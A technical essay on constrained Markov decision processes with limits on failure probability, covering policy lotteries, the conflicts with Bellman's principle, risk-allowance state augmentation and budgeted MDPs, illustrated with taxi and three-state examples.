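An agent can draw a deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it to the end, instead of randomizing during the run. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows that with K constraints, some such lottery over at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. With a single limit on failure probability, the agent therefore needs to draw between at most two policies, which differ in only one state.

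The weights in this lottery are usually not the probabilities that the agent would use at each visit. If the agent randomizes only in state s, the weight of the policy that always takes action a there is

w(a) = y(s, a) / (expected visits to s when the agent always takes a there).

A taxi makes 10 rides on average if it always goes fast and 2 if it always goes slow. The weights are therefore 5/10 and 1/2, so the driver should toss a fair coin at the start of the shift. Tossing the same coin before every ride would earn only 5, with a failure probability of 0.033. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and draw "always fast" for the whole shift with probability 5/6, which raises the failure probability to 0.167, well above the limit.

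With the correct weights, the lottery and the ride-by-ride policy have the same occupancy measure, so all their expected totals are equal. But the lottery never mixes fast and slow rides within a shift, while the ride-by-ride policy often does. One policy can therefore meet a requirement that depends on the whole run, such as a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget, when the other does not.

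### Is a lottery over policies safe?

Under the lottery, the taxi spends half of its shifts following a policy with a failure probability of 0.2, twice the threshold. A passenger who knew the lottery had picked this policy could reasonably object that the taxi is unsafe, even though the lottery might have picked the other one.

One reply is that the constraint P(s₀) ≤ θ only limits the average risk. The car that always crashes in fog also satisfies it at θ = 0.1, without randomizing. If a company uses the threshold to limit the number of crashes in its fleet, the lottery works, because 1,000 shifts lead to 100 crashes on average, the same as if every shift had a risk of 0.1. The lottery fails if the threshold is supposed to protect each passenger.

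But the driver can ignore the coin, whereas the car can't do anything about the fog. After drawing "always fast", a driver who applied the limit of 0.1 again from that point on would have to abandon the policy. This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal policy is itself optimal from whatever state it has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that under constraints on expected frequencies of states and actions, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. Constraints on each individual run don't have this drawback.

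The strength of the objection depends on when the agent randomizes. The three policies below all earn 11 and have a failure probability of 0.1, assessed at the start of the shift. They differ in how high the probability of a later crash can get during the shift, once the driver knows the result of the latest draw.

| Policy | Highest risk still ahead |
|---|---|
| Draw "always fast" or "always slow" once, with equal weights | 0.2 |
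| Go fast with probability 5/6 on every ride | 0.11 |
| Go fast six times, randomize on the seventh ride, then go slow | 0.1 |

For the second policy, the 0.11 is the fast ride's 0.02 risk plus 0.09 from the 0.9 chance of facing the usual 0.1 risk again. For the third, the remaining risk is highest at the start and falls with each fast ride the taxi completes. The three policies are equivalent in the linear program, although only the third never exceeds the threshold partway through a shift. So the objection applies more to choosing a whole policy at random than to randomization in general. In the three-action example, however, there is only one decision to make, and any policy that earns 7 must sometimes take an action with a failure probability of 0.2.

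### When randomization is unnecessary

Randomizing is unnecessary when a deterministic policy lies on the upper edge of the hull exactly at the threshold, as happens in the three-action example at θ = 0 and θ = 0.2. It is also unnecessary when the unconstrained optimum satisfies the constraint.

A more general exception concerns processes with continuous states. Feinberg and Piunovskiy call an MDP atomless if no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. They prove that for every policy in such a process, some deterministic stationary policy has the same expected totals. Their theorem requires a fixed starting distribution, finitely many criteria and, in its basic form, bounded rewards with a common discount. It also covers undiscounted totals if runs end quickly enough under all policies, and in that case the terminal state may have positive probability.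 *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) applies the theorem to constrained problems with unbounded rewards.

The theorem holds because variation in the state can replace the coin. Suppose the agent in the three-action example first reads the wind speed, which is continuous and has no effect on rewards or failures. If the agent takes the risky action when the speed is below its median and the safe action otherwise, it earns 7 with a failure probability of 0.1. The policy is deterministic because the same reading always leads to the same action.

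This policy gives a designer few of the expected benefits of determinism. It is true that the car took the shortcut because the wind was below its median, but that is no better a reason than a coin toss, and the failure probability on calm days is still 0.2. A digital sensor also has only finitely many readings, so in practice the policy may match the randomized one only approximately.

Memory can also replace randomization. Chen and Feinberg (2007), in *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes*, use dynamic programming to construct the best non-randomized policies under constraints on expected discounted total cost. Such a policy can act differently on different visits to the same state. For example, the taxi can go fast on the first six rides, slow on the seventh, fast on the eighth and slow from then on. This policy earns 10.91 with a failure probability of 0.099,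 while the best permitted deterministic policy without memory earns 2. Adding more fast rides at the right points later in the shift brings the reward as close to 11 as the designer likes.

This works because the taxi has many later rides, each less likely to take place than the one before, so the driver can use up the remaining risk in ever smaller portions. A process with few decisions may not offer portions of the right size. The three-action example has only one decision and no history to remember, so without randomization the agent can't do better than 6.

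## What it means to be optimal and safe in every state

The constrained problem and its linear program both fix where the run starts. A policy that is optimal for that start can take any action in states it never visits, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes for MDPs in general. If a self-driving car follows such a policy and its model is slightly wrong, the car may end up in a state for which nobody chose a sensible action.

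### Three versions of the problem

A designer who wants a policy to work from more than one starting state has to decide what to compare it against. The definitions below differ in that choice.

- In the single-start problem, the policy has to maximize V(s₀) subject to P(s₀) ≤ θ.
- In the every-start problem, one policy has to solve the single-start problem for every state s in the role of s₀. From s, it competes against all policies with P(s) ≤ θ, even those that exceed the limit from other states.
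- In the uniform problem, the policy has to satisfy P(s) ≤ θ from every state s. It competes only against policies that do the same, and from every state its value must be at least as high as theirs.

A solution to the every-start problem also solves the uniform problem, because it meets the limit in every state and is optimal among a larger set of policies, but the converse doesn't hold.

Failure states have P = 1 by definition, so the limit can't apply to them. We assume for now that from every other state, some policy keeps the failure probability within θ. A single deterministic policy minimizes P from every state, so that policy meets the limit from all these states. The uniform constraint can therefore always be met on its own, and a conflict can arise only when the designer also wants the highest reward.

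*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) poses the uniform problem for deterministic policies with a limit on expected discounted cost. According to the paper, most of the literature instead fixes a starting state or distribution and allows randomization, because a policy's feasibility and optimality may both depend on where the run starts.

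### Two states that share one allowance

In a constructed example with θ = 0.1, the agent has no choice of action in state a. It fails there with probability 0.05 and otherwise moves to state c. In c it takes either a risky action, with reward 10 and failure probability 0.1, or a safe action, with reward 4 and no risk of failure. The run then ends, and the agent receives the action's reward whether or not it fails in c. The example omits discounting, which would only multiply V(a) by γ.

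From c, the risky action is best and just meets the limit. From a, the same action gives P(a) = 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1 = 0.145, which exceeds the limit. No policy solves the every-start problem, since a solution would have to take the risky action in runs that start in c and the safe one in runs that start in a. Among deterministic policies, the uniform problem does have a solution, which is to take the safe action, because only that action meets the limit from both states.

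Now let a lead to c or d with probability 0.475 each, where d offers the same two actions as c. There are four deterministic stationary policies.

| In c | In d | V(a) | V(c) | V(d) | P(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 3.8 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Risky | Safe | 6.65 | 10 | 4 | 0.0975 |
| Safe | Risky | 6.65 | 4 | 10 | 0.0975 |
| Risky | Risky | 9.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.145 |

The first three policies meet the limit from every state. Taking the risk only in c is best from c, and taking it only in d is best from d. These two policies are equally good from a. No feasible policy is best from both c and d, so this time even the uniform problem has no solution.

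The immediate risk in a uses 0.05 of the threshold, leaving 0.05 for later risk. Each risky action adds 0.475 · 0.1 = 0.0475, so a policy can include one of them but not both and stay within the threshold.

Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. Let the agent take the risky action with probability x in c and y in d. Then P(a) = 0.05 + 0.0475(x + y), and the limit requires x + y ≤ 20/19, or about 1.05. The best policy from c has x = 1 and the best from d has y = 1, but together they would need x + y = 2. All that randomization contributes is the use of the last 0.0025 of the threshold. It raises the best V(a) from 6.65 to 6.8, and from a every split with x + y = 20/19 is equally good. (A policy that remembers whether the run passed through a can avoid the conflict.)

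*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion when the constraint applies to the starting distribution rather than to every state. In its example, which is almost the same as the blog post's, most starting distributions have only one optimal stationary policy. That policy changes with the distribution, so no stationary policy, randomized or not, is optimal for all starting distributions.

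The conflict between c and d depends on the danger in a. If the agent couldn't fail in a, P(a) would be an average of P(c) and P(d), so it couldn't exceed 0.1 when both of them are at most 0.1. The agent could then take both risks, and that policy would be best from every state. In general, the uniform constraint makes the choices in different states depend on each other only if some earlier state carries a direct risk of failure or can lead to a state where no policy meets θ. On a road, almost every state carries a small direct risk, so designers can expect such conflicts.

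### Spreading the start over all states

Finding a policy that is optimal from every state is simple when there is no constraint. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, a policy that is optimal for this distribution is also optimal for every other starting distribution. This method fails once a constraint is added.

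Suppose runs start in a, c and d with probability 1/3 each, and the designer limits the average failure probability to 0.1. The best stationary policy then has x + y ≈ 1.69, which gives P(a) ≈ 0.13. This is above 0.1, but runs that start in c and d fail rarely enough to keep the average within the limit.

The designer could instead keep the limit in every state and average only the reward. The starting probabilities then settle the conflict between c and d by weighting their rewards, so the best policy takes the risk in whichever of the two is the more common starting state. If they are equally common, all splits that use up the allowance are equally good.

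A policy that works well from one starting state can break the limit or earn too little from another. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore measures a policy's regret, its shortfall compared with the best policy, as a pair of numbers. In the example, taking both risks is optimal if all runs start in c or d, but from a it exceeds the limit by 0.045. Taking the risk only in c never exceeds the limit, but from d it earns 6 less than it could.

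### What Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki require instead

Since a single best policy may not exist, Lee and colleagues describe the policy they want through properties that are easier to satisfy. In their 2021 paper, they call a state safe if P(s) ≤ θ under the policy in question and unsafe otherwise. For deterministic policies, they require the following:

1. In a safe state, no policy with an equal or lower failure probability has a higher value. In an unsafe state, no policy with an equal or higher value has a lower failure probability.
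2. In an unsafe state, the failure probability is as low as possible, compared with policies that act the same way in all safe states.
3. If θ rises, P(s) doesn't fall in any state, and V(s) doesn't fall in any state that is safe under the new threshold.

A fourth property, that the policy is a fixed point of a certain update rule, concerns how an algorithm might find it.

The requirement about reward in safe states is hard to object to, because if a policy breaks it, another policy earns more from the same state at no extra risk. Lee and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that any solution to the single-start problem from s meets this requirement in s. A policy with more value and no more risk would also be feasible, so the solution would not be optimal. But the requirement only rules out policies that give up reward without reducing risk. In the example with a, c and d, all four policies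 meet it, including the one that never takes a risk. That policy earns little, but no other policy earns more at the same level of risk.

The least-unsafe requirement of Lee and colleagues puts safety first in unsafe states but allows it to be traded against reward in safe states. Despite its name, the requirement compares a policy only with others that act the same way in safe states. Suppose the agent fails in a with probability 0.15 instead of 0.05, so that no policy can bring P(a) to 0.1 or below. Taking both risks still satisfies the requirement with P(a) = 0.235, although safe actions in c and d would reduce P(a) to 0.15. In the 2023 version, the comparison covers all policies that are no safer from any safe state, but taking both risks still satisfies the requirement in this example.

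This can be defended on the grounds that if state a can't be made safe anyway, agents that start in c needn't give up reward for its sake, though someone in a would disagree.

A more serious problem is that the definition of unsafe states depends on the policy's own failure probabilities, not on what is achievable. With the original figures, taking both risks gives P(a) = 0.145, so a counts as unsafe. Since the agent has no choice in a, the policy automatically meets the least-unsafe requirement there, even though two other policies take one risk each and keep a within the limit. A designer who wants every state to be safe if it can be has to require that separately.

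Monotonicity formalizes the idea that a weaker constraint should lead to a less cautious policy. It also makes the threshold easier to use, since an engineer who relaxes θ and sees the car slow down in some states will have trouble predicting the next adjustment's effect. In the example, the requirement rules out switching from taking the risk in c at θ = 0.1 to taking it in d at θ = 0.12, because V(c) would fall from 10 to 4 even though the limit is looser.

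But requiring monotonicity can lower the reward. Suppose the risky action in c now has a reward of 6 and a failure probability of 0.06, and the one in d has a reward of 10 and a failure probability of 0.09. The deterministic policies that take some risk compare as follows for runs that start in a.

| Risk taken in | V(a) | P(a) | Feasible at θ = 0.09? | Feasible at θ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
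| c only | 4.75 | 0.0785 | Yes | Yes |
| d only | 6.65 | 0.0928 | No | Yes |
| c and d | 7.6 | 0.1213 | No | No |

When θ rises from 0.09 to 0.1, the best policy from a drops the risk in c so that it can take the one in d and still satisfy the safety constraint. This lowers both V(c) and P(c), which violates monotonicity. A designer who insists on monotone behavior must either keep the inferior risk at θ = 0.1 or take no risk at θ = 0.09. Similarly, a little more room in a bag can lead someone to swap a small item for a larger one. Monotonicity is a reasonable preference, but it doesn't follow from optimality.

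Very different policies can satisfy all three requirements. One is the policy with the highest V among those that minimize P from every state. If every run eventually ends, as Lee and colleagues assume, this policy satisfies the requirements at every threshold, because no policy is safer, no equally safe policy earns more, and a policy that never changes with θ is trivially monotone. In the example, it never takes a risk. The agent can also satisfy all three requirements by taking both risks whenever θ ≥ 0.1 and neither when θ is lower, which gives P(a) = 0.145 at θ = 0.1. At that threshold, the fixed-point property rules out the policy that takes no risks, but not the one that takes both.

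### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv published an early example of such a conflict in 1996, in *On constrained Markov decision processes*. The example limits a long-run average instead of a failure probability. The expected share of time that the process spends in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

From the starting state x, the process moves with probability 0.5 to a group of states that it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to y, where the agent makes its only decision, a choice between two groups of states. One pays $10 per step, with 5% of the time spent in bad states, and the other pays $20 per step, with 10%.

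Starting in x, the two choices give

- 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.125 for the $10 group
- 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.15 for the $20 group.

Starting in x, only the $10 group is feasible. Starting in y, the $20 group's figure is 0.1, within the limit, and it pays twice as much. So the policy that is optimal from x, because it is the only feasible one, stops being optimal when the process reaches y. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality if "optimal" refers to the same constraint throughout.

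The conflict would be the same if the figures were failure probabilities. It is the milder kind, as in the constructed example without d. The every-start problem has no solution for Haviv's process, but only one policy meets the limit from both x and y, so it is automatically the best policy that does.

### Replies to Haviv

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, defend a version of the principle. The usual wording says that the remaining decisions must be optimal from the state the agent has reached, but it doesn't say that they must be optimal for an unchanged problem. On the way from x to y, the agent has spent part of its limit. In terms of failure probabilities, suppose that runs from x reach y with probability q, and that all other runs add R to P(x). The limit that applies in y is then

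θ_y = (θ − R) / q.

With Haviv's numbers, R = 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 and q = 0.5, so θ_y = 0.05. The $20 group exceeds this limit and the $10 group just meets it, so the policy is optimal in y for the adjusted constraint. Chong and colleagues prove this more generally for policies that satisfy certain optimality conditions, which include a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint.

The formula also describes the conflict between c and d. What the agent may do in c depends on what it would have done in d. If the agent acts safely in d, the limit in c is 0.05/0.475 ≈ 0.105, and the risky action is allowed. If it takes the risk in d, the limit in c drops to 0.0025/0.475 ≈ 0.005, and the risky action is forbidden.

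Chong and colleagues doubt that their reply would or should satisfy Haviv, because the danger of the group with 20% bad states rules out the $20 choice even when the process is in y and can no longer enter that group. This conflicts with time consistency, the requirement that optimal decisions not depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. Economists have studied related problems since the 1950s, for people whose preferences change over time.

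The second example shows that adjusted limits can also become absurdly loose. A person wins a lottery with a small probability ε. The expected share of time they are broke must not exceed 0.3. If they don't win, they live modestly and are broke 20% of the time, which leaves some of the limit unused. After a win, the adjusted limit is 0.2 + 0.1/ε. For ε = 0.01 this is 10.2, and since no share of time can exceed 1, the limit no longer restricts anything. The optimal policy is to squander the money, because a win is so unlikely that being broke afterward hardly affects the average.

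Haviv's remedy is to impose the limit on each individual run. A policy is then feasible from x only if it is feasible from every state it can reach, so the lottery winner may no longer squander the money. But as Haviv points out, no policy is feasible in his example under this rule, because half of all runs end up in the group with 20% bad states whatever decisions are made. The remedy is even less useful for failure probabilities. A run can spend 10% of its time in bad states, but it either fails or doesn't, so any limit below 1 on individual runs would rule out all failures.

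Chong and colleagues instead propose constraining only what the agent can control. In Haviv's example, the limit would cover the $10 and $20 groups but not the third. The agent could then choose the $20 group, and the same policy would be optimal from x and y. In the constructed example, the limit would exclude the 0.05 risk in a. Both risky actions together add only 0.095, so the agent can take both, and a single policy is again optimal from every state.

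This proposal makes sense if θ is meant to judge the agent's decisions, because nobody can blame the agent for a danger it couldn't avoid. But it doesn't work if θ is meant to guarantee a limit on actual danger, because anyone who starts in state a still faces a failure probability of 0.145. Chong and colleagues extend their argument to the case in which the agent can influence whether it enters the third group. The argument is weaker there, because a limit that leaves that group out no longer requires the agent to avoid entering it.

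### Where the Bellman argument breaks down

The unconstrained argument relies on the fact that a better action in one state never lowers the value of another. This remains true under a constraint. Switching from the safe to the risky action in d raises V(d) and V(a) and leaves V(c) unchanged. But it also raises the risk at a, through the same transition probabilities. Starting from the policy with no risks, the agent can switch in either c or d and stay within the limit, but not in both. The improvement procedure therefore stops after one switch, and the policy it ends with depends on which state comes first.

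Safety constraints break the assumption that the agent can freely combine the best choices for different states. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe make the same point about backward induction, which computes the best choice for each state from the last step to the first. Without constraints, the best action probabilities can be found separately for each state, but constraints make these searches depend on each other. Their method gives a policy that doesn't depend on the initial state, but it guarantees only a lower bound on the reward, not the optimum.

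The best policy can depend on the initial state even when there is no risk of failure. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives an example in which an agent's actions need limited resources. If the agent starts in a state from which it won't reach a third state, its best policy is to do nothing in that third state and use the resources elsewhere. If it starts in another state, a different policy is the only optimal one. Osogami and Morimura point out in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* that objectives designed to avoid large losses can also make the best policy depend on the initial state, even without a constraint.

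With a threshold of zero, the Bellman argument works again. P(s) is a weighted sum of the successors' failure probabilities, and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. An action is therefore allowed in c exactly if all its possible successors can also avoid failure for certain. The agent's choice in d makes no difference, because there is no allowed risk to share. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves the corresponding result for runs of fixed length in which every step must be safe, namely that one deterministic policy, whose choices may depend on the time step, is optimal from every state in which the agent can still remain safe.

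Dynamic programming can still handle limits on expected cost, but the equations differ substantially from the standard ones and from those for worst-case limits. *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* derives such equations and shows that they have exactly one solution for discounted costs over an infinite horizon.

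## Carrying the remaining risk allowance in the state

In the example with states a, c and d, no policy was best from every state, because the agent had to act the same way in c whether it started there or came through a. An agent that starts in c can use the whole limit of 0.1, while one that came through a can use only what is left after the danger in a. The agent can distinguish the two cases if it keeps track of its risk allowance, the failure probability still permitted.

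### The rule and why it bounds the risk

Write b for the allowance. The agent's situation is now the pair (s, b), and a run starts in (s₀, θ). In each pair, the agent chooses an action a and also an allowance b(s′) for every state s′ to which the action may lead. Allowances lie between 0 and 1, and a failure state always gets 1. The agent may make any choice for which

Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b.

If the process then moves to s′, the agent continues from (s′, b(s′)).

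An agent that follows this rule at every step fails with probability at most θ. To see why, let bₜ be the allowance at step t, and let it stay at 1 once the run has failed. Whatever has happened so far, the rule makes the expected value of bₜ₊₁ at most bₜ. Averaged over all runs, the allowance therefore never rises, and E[bₜ] ≤ θ for every t. No allowance is negative, and every run that has failed by step t has an allowance of 1, so

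Pr(failure by step t) ≤ E[bₜ] ≤ θ.

As t grows, the left-hand side rises towards P(s₀), which therefore can't exceed θ either.

The rule permits every deterministic policy that meets the limit, even one that depends on the whole history. If the allowance at each point of the run equals the policy's failure probability from there on, the allowances satisfy the rule by the Bellman equation for P.

If the allowance b(s′) is below P*(s′), the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s′, the agent will eventually reach a pair in which the rule permits no action. The designer can prevent this by requiring b(s′) ≥ P*(s′). The agent can then always take the safest action and give each next state its P* value as its allowance. The same difficulty arises in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which studies agents that learn from recorded data under a budget for expected cost. An action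 is admissible there only if its expected cost from that point on is within the current budget, so a policy may be undefined in some states.

### One rule for every start

With the allowance in the state, dynamic programming works again. The highest value attainable from a pair satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a and b(·) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b(s′)) ],

where the maximum covers all choices that the rule permits. The earlier argument about improvement failed because a better action in d could push P(a) over the limit. Now the agent can only switch to actions that fit the allowance it already has in d, so the switch doesn't affect what it may do anywhere else. The discount factor appears in the equation for V and not in the rule, so a discounted reward and an undiscounted failure probability cause no trouble together, as they did in the linear program.

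In the example, a leads to failure with probability 0.05 and to c and d with probability 0.475 each. Starting in a with an allowance of 0.1, the agent needs

0.05 · 1 + 0.475 b(c) + 0.475 b(d) ≤ 0.1,

which means that b(c) and b(d) may add up to 0.05/0.475, or about 0.105. The risky action in c or d requires 0.1. One best deterministic choice is to give 0.1 to c and the remaining 0.005 to d, and then to take the risky action wherever the allowance is at least 0.1.

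| Situation | Allowance | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in a | 0.1 | (no choice) | 6.65 |
| Start in c | 0.1 | Risky | 10 |
| Start in d | 0.1 | Risky | 10 |
| In c, coming from a | 0.1 | Risky | 10 |
| In d, coming from a | 0.005 | Safe | 4 |

A single rule now achieves the best deterministic value from all three starting states.

The improvement is even larger in the taxi example. A fast ride ends in a crash with probability 0.02 and leads to another ride with probability 0.9, so the driver can pass on (b − 0.02)/0.9. After a slow ride, the shift continues with probability 0.5, and the driver can pass on 2b. A shift that has ended safely needs no allowance, so its share goes to the shifts that continue. One possible rule is to go fast whenever b is at least 0.02. The allowance then falls from 0.1 to 0.012 over the first six rides, all of them fast. The seventh ride is slow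 and raises it to 0.024, which is enough for a fast eighth ride. Three slow rides follow, and the twelfth is fast again. This rule uses up the whole limit in the long run and earns 11, which matches the best randomized policy without any randomizing, compared with 2 for the best permitted deterministic policy without memory.

### What the allowance costs

The agent needs to remember only one number instead of the whole history. Other choices of state are much larger. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, for example, use the list of current probabilities of all the original states as the state for dynamic programming. That list evolves deterministically, but with 1,000 original states the value function depends on 1,000 numbers, and with constraints it has no closed form.

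Even a single continuous number in the state makes the model infinite. The designer can avoid this by restricting allowances to a grid, such as multiples of 0.01. The guarantee still holds, because the proof works for any allowances that satisfy the rule. The only drawback of a coarse grid is lower reward. If the grid in the example consisted of multiples of 0.03, the risky action would need an allowance of 0.12, and an agent starting in a could not take it in either c or d.

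The agent also has to split the remaining risk allowance among the possible successor states at every step, so an action with 50 possible successors requires 50 allowances. For deterministic policies, finding the best split is itself a hard combinatorial problem. McMahan's algorithm avoids searching over risks by carrying the value the policy still has to achieve.

The split may also be unacceptable. The allowance is the adjusted limit that Chong and colleagues offered in reply to Haviv, so it too can restrict the agent because of dangers it has already passed. The rule also doesn't keep b(s′) below θ. For example, the car that always crashes in fog satisfies the rule at θ = 0.1. Fog occurs on 5% of trips, so an allowance of 1 in fog uses 0.05 of the limit. The remaining 0.05 gives the other trips an allowance of 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 each, which is more than the 0.04 they need.

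A designer who finds this unacceptable can also require b(s′) ≤ θ outside failure states. Because the proof applies from any point in a run, the probability of a later failure then never exceeds θ during the run. The agent may earn less under this cap, and it must avoid every state from which no policy can keep the failure probability within θ. The best deterministic policies for the taxi and the a-c-d example already satisfy the cap.

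### Why randomization can still help

When c gets an allowance of 0.1, a deterministic agent can't use the 0.005 left for d, because no action in d has a failure probability between 0 and 0.1. The deterministic value of d is a step function of the allowance, equal to 4 below 0.1 and 10 at or above it.

A randomizing agent can replace its allowance with a random one that has the same mean. In d, it can draw an allowance of 0.1 with probability 0.053 and 0 otherwise, and take the risky action if it draws 0.1. The average over draws and successors still satisfies the rule, so the same proof applies. The value of d becomes 4 + 60b for allowances b up to 0.1, and V(a) rises from 6.65 to 6.8.

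### Budgeted MDPs

This construction first appeared in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016), where an advertiser shows ads to many customers and may spend only a certain amount of money on average. In the paper's budgeted MDP, value depends on both the state and the budget. The agent subtracts the cost of an action from the budget, then assigns a budget to each possible next state so that the probability-weighted sum of these budgets is at most what remains. Replacing the cost with the action's direct probability of failure gives the rule for risk allowances.

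Boutilier and Lu prove that, over a finite horizon, each state's deterministic value is a step function of the remaining allowance with finitely many steps, and its randomized value is concave and piecewise linear. Because of this concavity, an agent using randomized policies can find the best split by giving allowance first to the successor where an extra unit adds the most value, then to the next best, until none is left. The transition probabilities don't affect this order, because they scale a successor's use of the allowance and its added value equally. If the risky action in d gave a reward of 5 instead of 10, an extra unit of allowance would add 60 in c and 10 in d, so c would come first.

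The number of segments can grow exponentially with the horizon. In a small advertising model with 15 states and 50 steps, the exact solution had an average of 3,066 segments per state and took about 18 minutes to compute. Boutilier and Lu cut the time to 29 seconds by merging similar segments in the first 45 rounds and computing only the last five exactly. No value was off by more than 0.21, in a model where values reached at least 58. Merging segments aggressively in every round took 10 seconds but led to errors of up to 4.84. Boutilier and Lu also solved a model with about 452,000 states derived from real customer data, though only with aggressive merging.

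To get the promised value, the agent has to act on the budget assigned to the state it reaches, even if more or less money is left. Boutilier and Lu compared this with a policy that looks only at how much of a customer's original budget remains. With 1,000 customers and a total budget of 10,000, acting on the assigned budget earned 18,110 and acting on the remaining budget earned 6,329. The remaining-budget policy also has a harder task, because it is meant to keep spending on each customer within the budget, whereas the other policy overspent on about a third of customers. In the large model, where ads had little influence on behavior, the two earned almost the same.

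*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities. It uses a neural network to estimate reward and cost for every combination of state, action and budget. The paper proves that a single policy, which mixes at most two choices at a time, is optimal for every pair of state and budget.

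That result relies on the simplification that the agent chooses one next budget for each action, which applies in whatever state follows. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps to that budget. In the a-c-d example with a reward of 5 for the risky action in d, a shared budget would be 0.053 for both c and d, and the best randomized V(a) would be 5.55, compared with 6.68 with separate budgets. A shared budget makes sense for a learner that can't list the possible next states, but it prevents the agent from allowing more risk in the states where risk adds the most reward.

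Carrara and colleagues also show that their update may not converge. A standard Bellman update brings any two candidate solutions closer together, but theirs can push them apart. If two choices have nearly the same cost and very different rewards, a tiny error in the estimated costs changes the best mixture completely. The procedure still converged in their experiments.

Carrara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated phone system for restaurant bookings and on a simulated two-lane road, where the cost was the share of time a car spent in the oncoming lane. A single trained model did almost as well as a set of ten models, each trained with a different fixed penalty weight on cost. It stayed within every budget in the phone task, but on the road, a car with a budget of 0 still had an expected cost of about 0.1, or roughly a tenth of its time in the oncoming lane. The researchers attribute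 this to approximation by the network and to the use of samples instead of true probabilities. The proof for risk allowances also requires the true T, so an allowance computed from underestimated risks does not guarantee that the safety constraint holds.

### Recording the past instead

Work on joint chance constraints also enlarges the state, but usually to record what has happened rather than what the agent may still risk. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds the yes-or-no flag for whether the run has been safe so far. It shows that, for a fixed number of steps, an optimal policy can be a mixture of two deterministic policies that depend on the time, the state and the flag. A companion paper, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), draws one such policy at the start of the run and follows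 it to the end, without losing reward compared with randomizing along the way. In terms of allowances, this is a lottery before the first step, like the taxi driver's coin toss between 0.2 and 0. The flag alone can't resolve the conflict between starting states, because it is "safe" in c whether or not the run came through a.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) drops the fixed horizon. Besides the flag, its state contains a marker for the first violation and the current discount weight γᵗ. The weight is needed because later rewards count for less while later failures count in full, so the best trade-off between the two changes over time. An allowance makes the weight unnecessary, since the problem from any pair (s, b) is the same at every step. The paper's method penalizes failure by λ and adjusts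 λ until the constraint holds, separately for each starting state.

Cordiano and colleagues claim that this procedure converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible. The three-action example contradicts the claim. It can be written with continuous dynamics to meet their assumptions, and only a randomized policy achieves its optimum of 7. At λ = 30 the risky and the safe action are equally good. As λ settles around 30, the procedure keeps switching between them, and the failure probability jumps between 0.2 and 0. The proof assumes without justification that these probabilities converge. In systems with continuous noise and many later decisions, a deterministic policy may well be optimal, for the same reason as in atomless processes, but the proof doesn't establish this.

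*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* aims to stop agents from failing on purpose to save costs, and its method needs more memory than a flag. After the last step, the controller also chooses whether the run counts. A run that counts adds its cost to the objective and, if it was safe, contributes to the required share of safe runs. A run that doesn't count contributes to neither. The best choice is to count a safe run only if its total cost is below a level set by λ, so the state has to include the cost accumulated so far. The paper proves that some optimal policy depends only on the time, the original state and this accumulated cost, though it may have to randomize.

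In the experiments, a simulated robot had 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles with as little driving as possible. Position and accumulated cost were divided into 562,500 cells, and one backward pass for a fixed λ took 80 to 110 seconds. In an environment where the short route led through a narrow slit in an obstacle, raising λ from 14 to 20 increased the share of successful runs from 46% to 96% and their average cost from 12.4 to 17.0, because the robot took the longer route instead. At a required success rate of 60%, successful runs had a lower average cost than under the standard formulation in all four environments. The largest reduction, from 9.21 to 7.04, was in an environment with scattered round obstacles.

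Unlike a grid for allowances, a grid for positions can make a policy less safe than its calculated figure. The paper bounds this loss of safety by the product of the number of steps, the size of the safe area, the diameter of a cell and a constant for how sharply the transition probabilities vary with position. For the noise and cell sizes used in the experiments, this product is well over 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing about them. The reported safety levels rest instead on 1,000 simulated runs per policy.

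Finer cells would tighten the bound, but their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reinforcement learning needs no grid, but it took between 91 and 132 minutes per environment and found higher-cost routes in three of the four. In one environment with a slit, it never learned to use the shortcut, and successful runs had an average cost of 16.30 instead of 14.31.

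## Finding the best deterministic policy

If reward and cost use the same discount factor, a linear program can find the best randomized policy in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic stationary policy is NP-hard, even though there are only finitely many of them. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

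### A knapsack problem with two steps

In the example with states a, c and d, the threshold allowed one risky action but not two. When more states have risky actions under the same threshold, choosing among these actions is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag of limited capacity.

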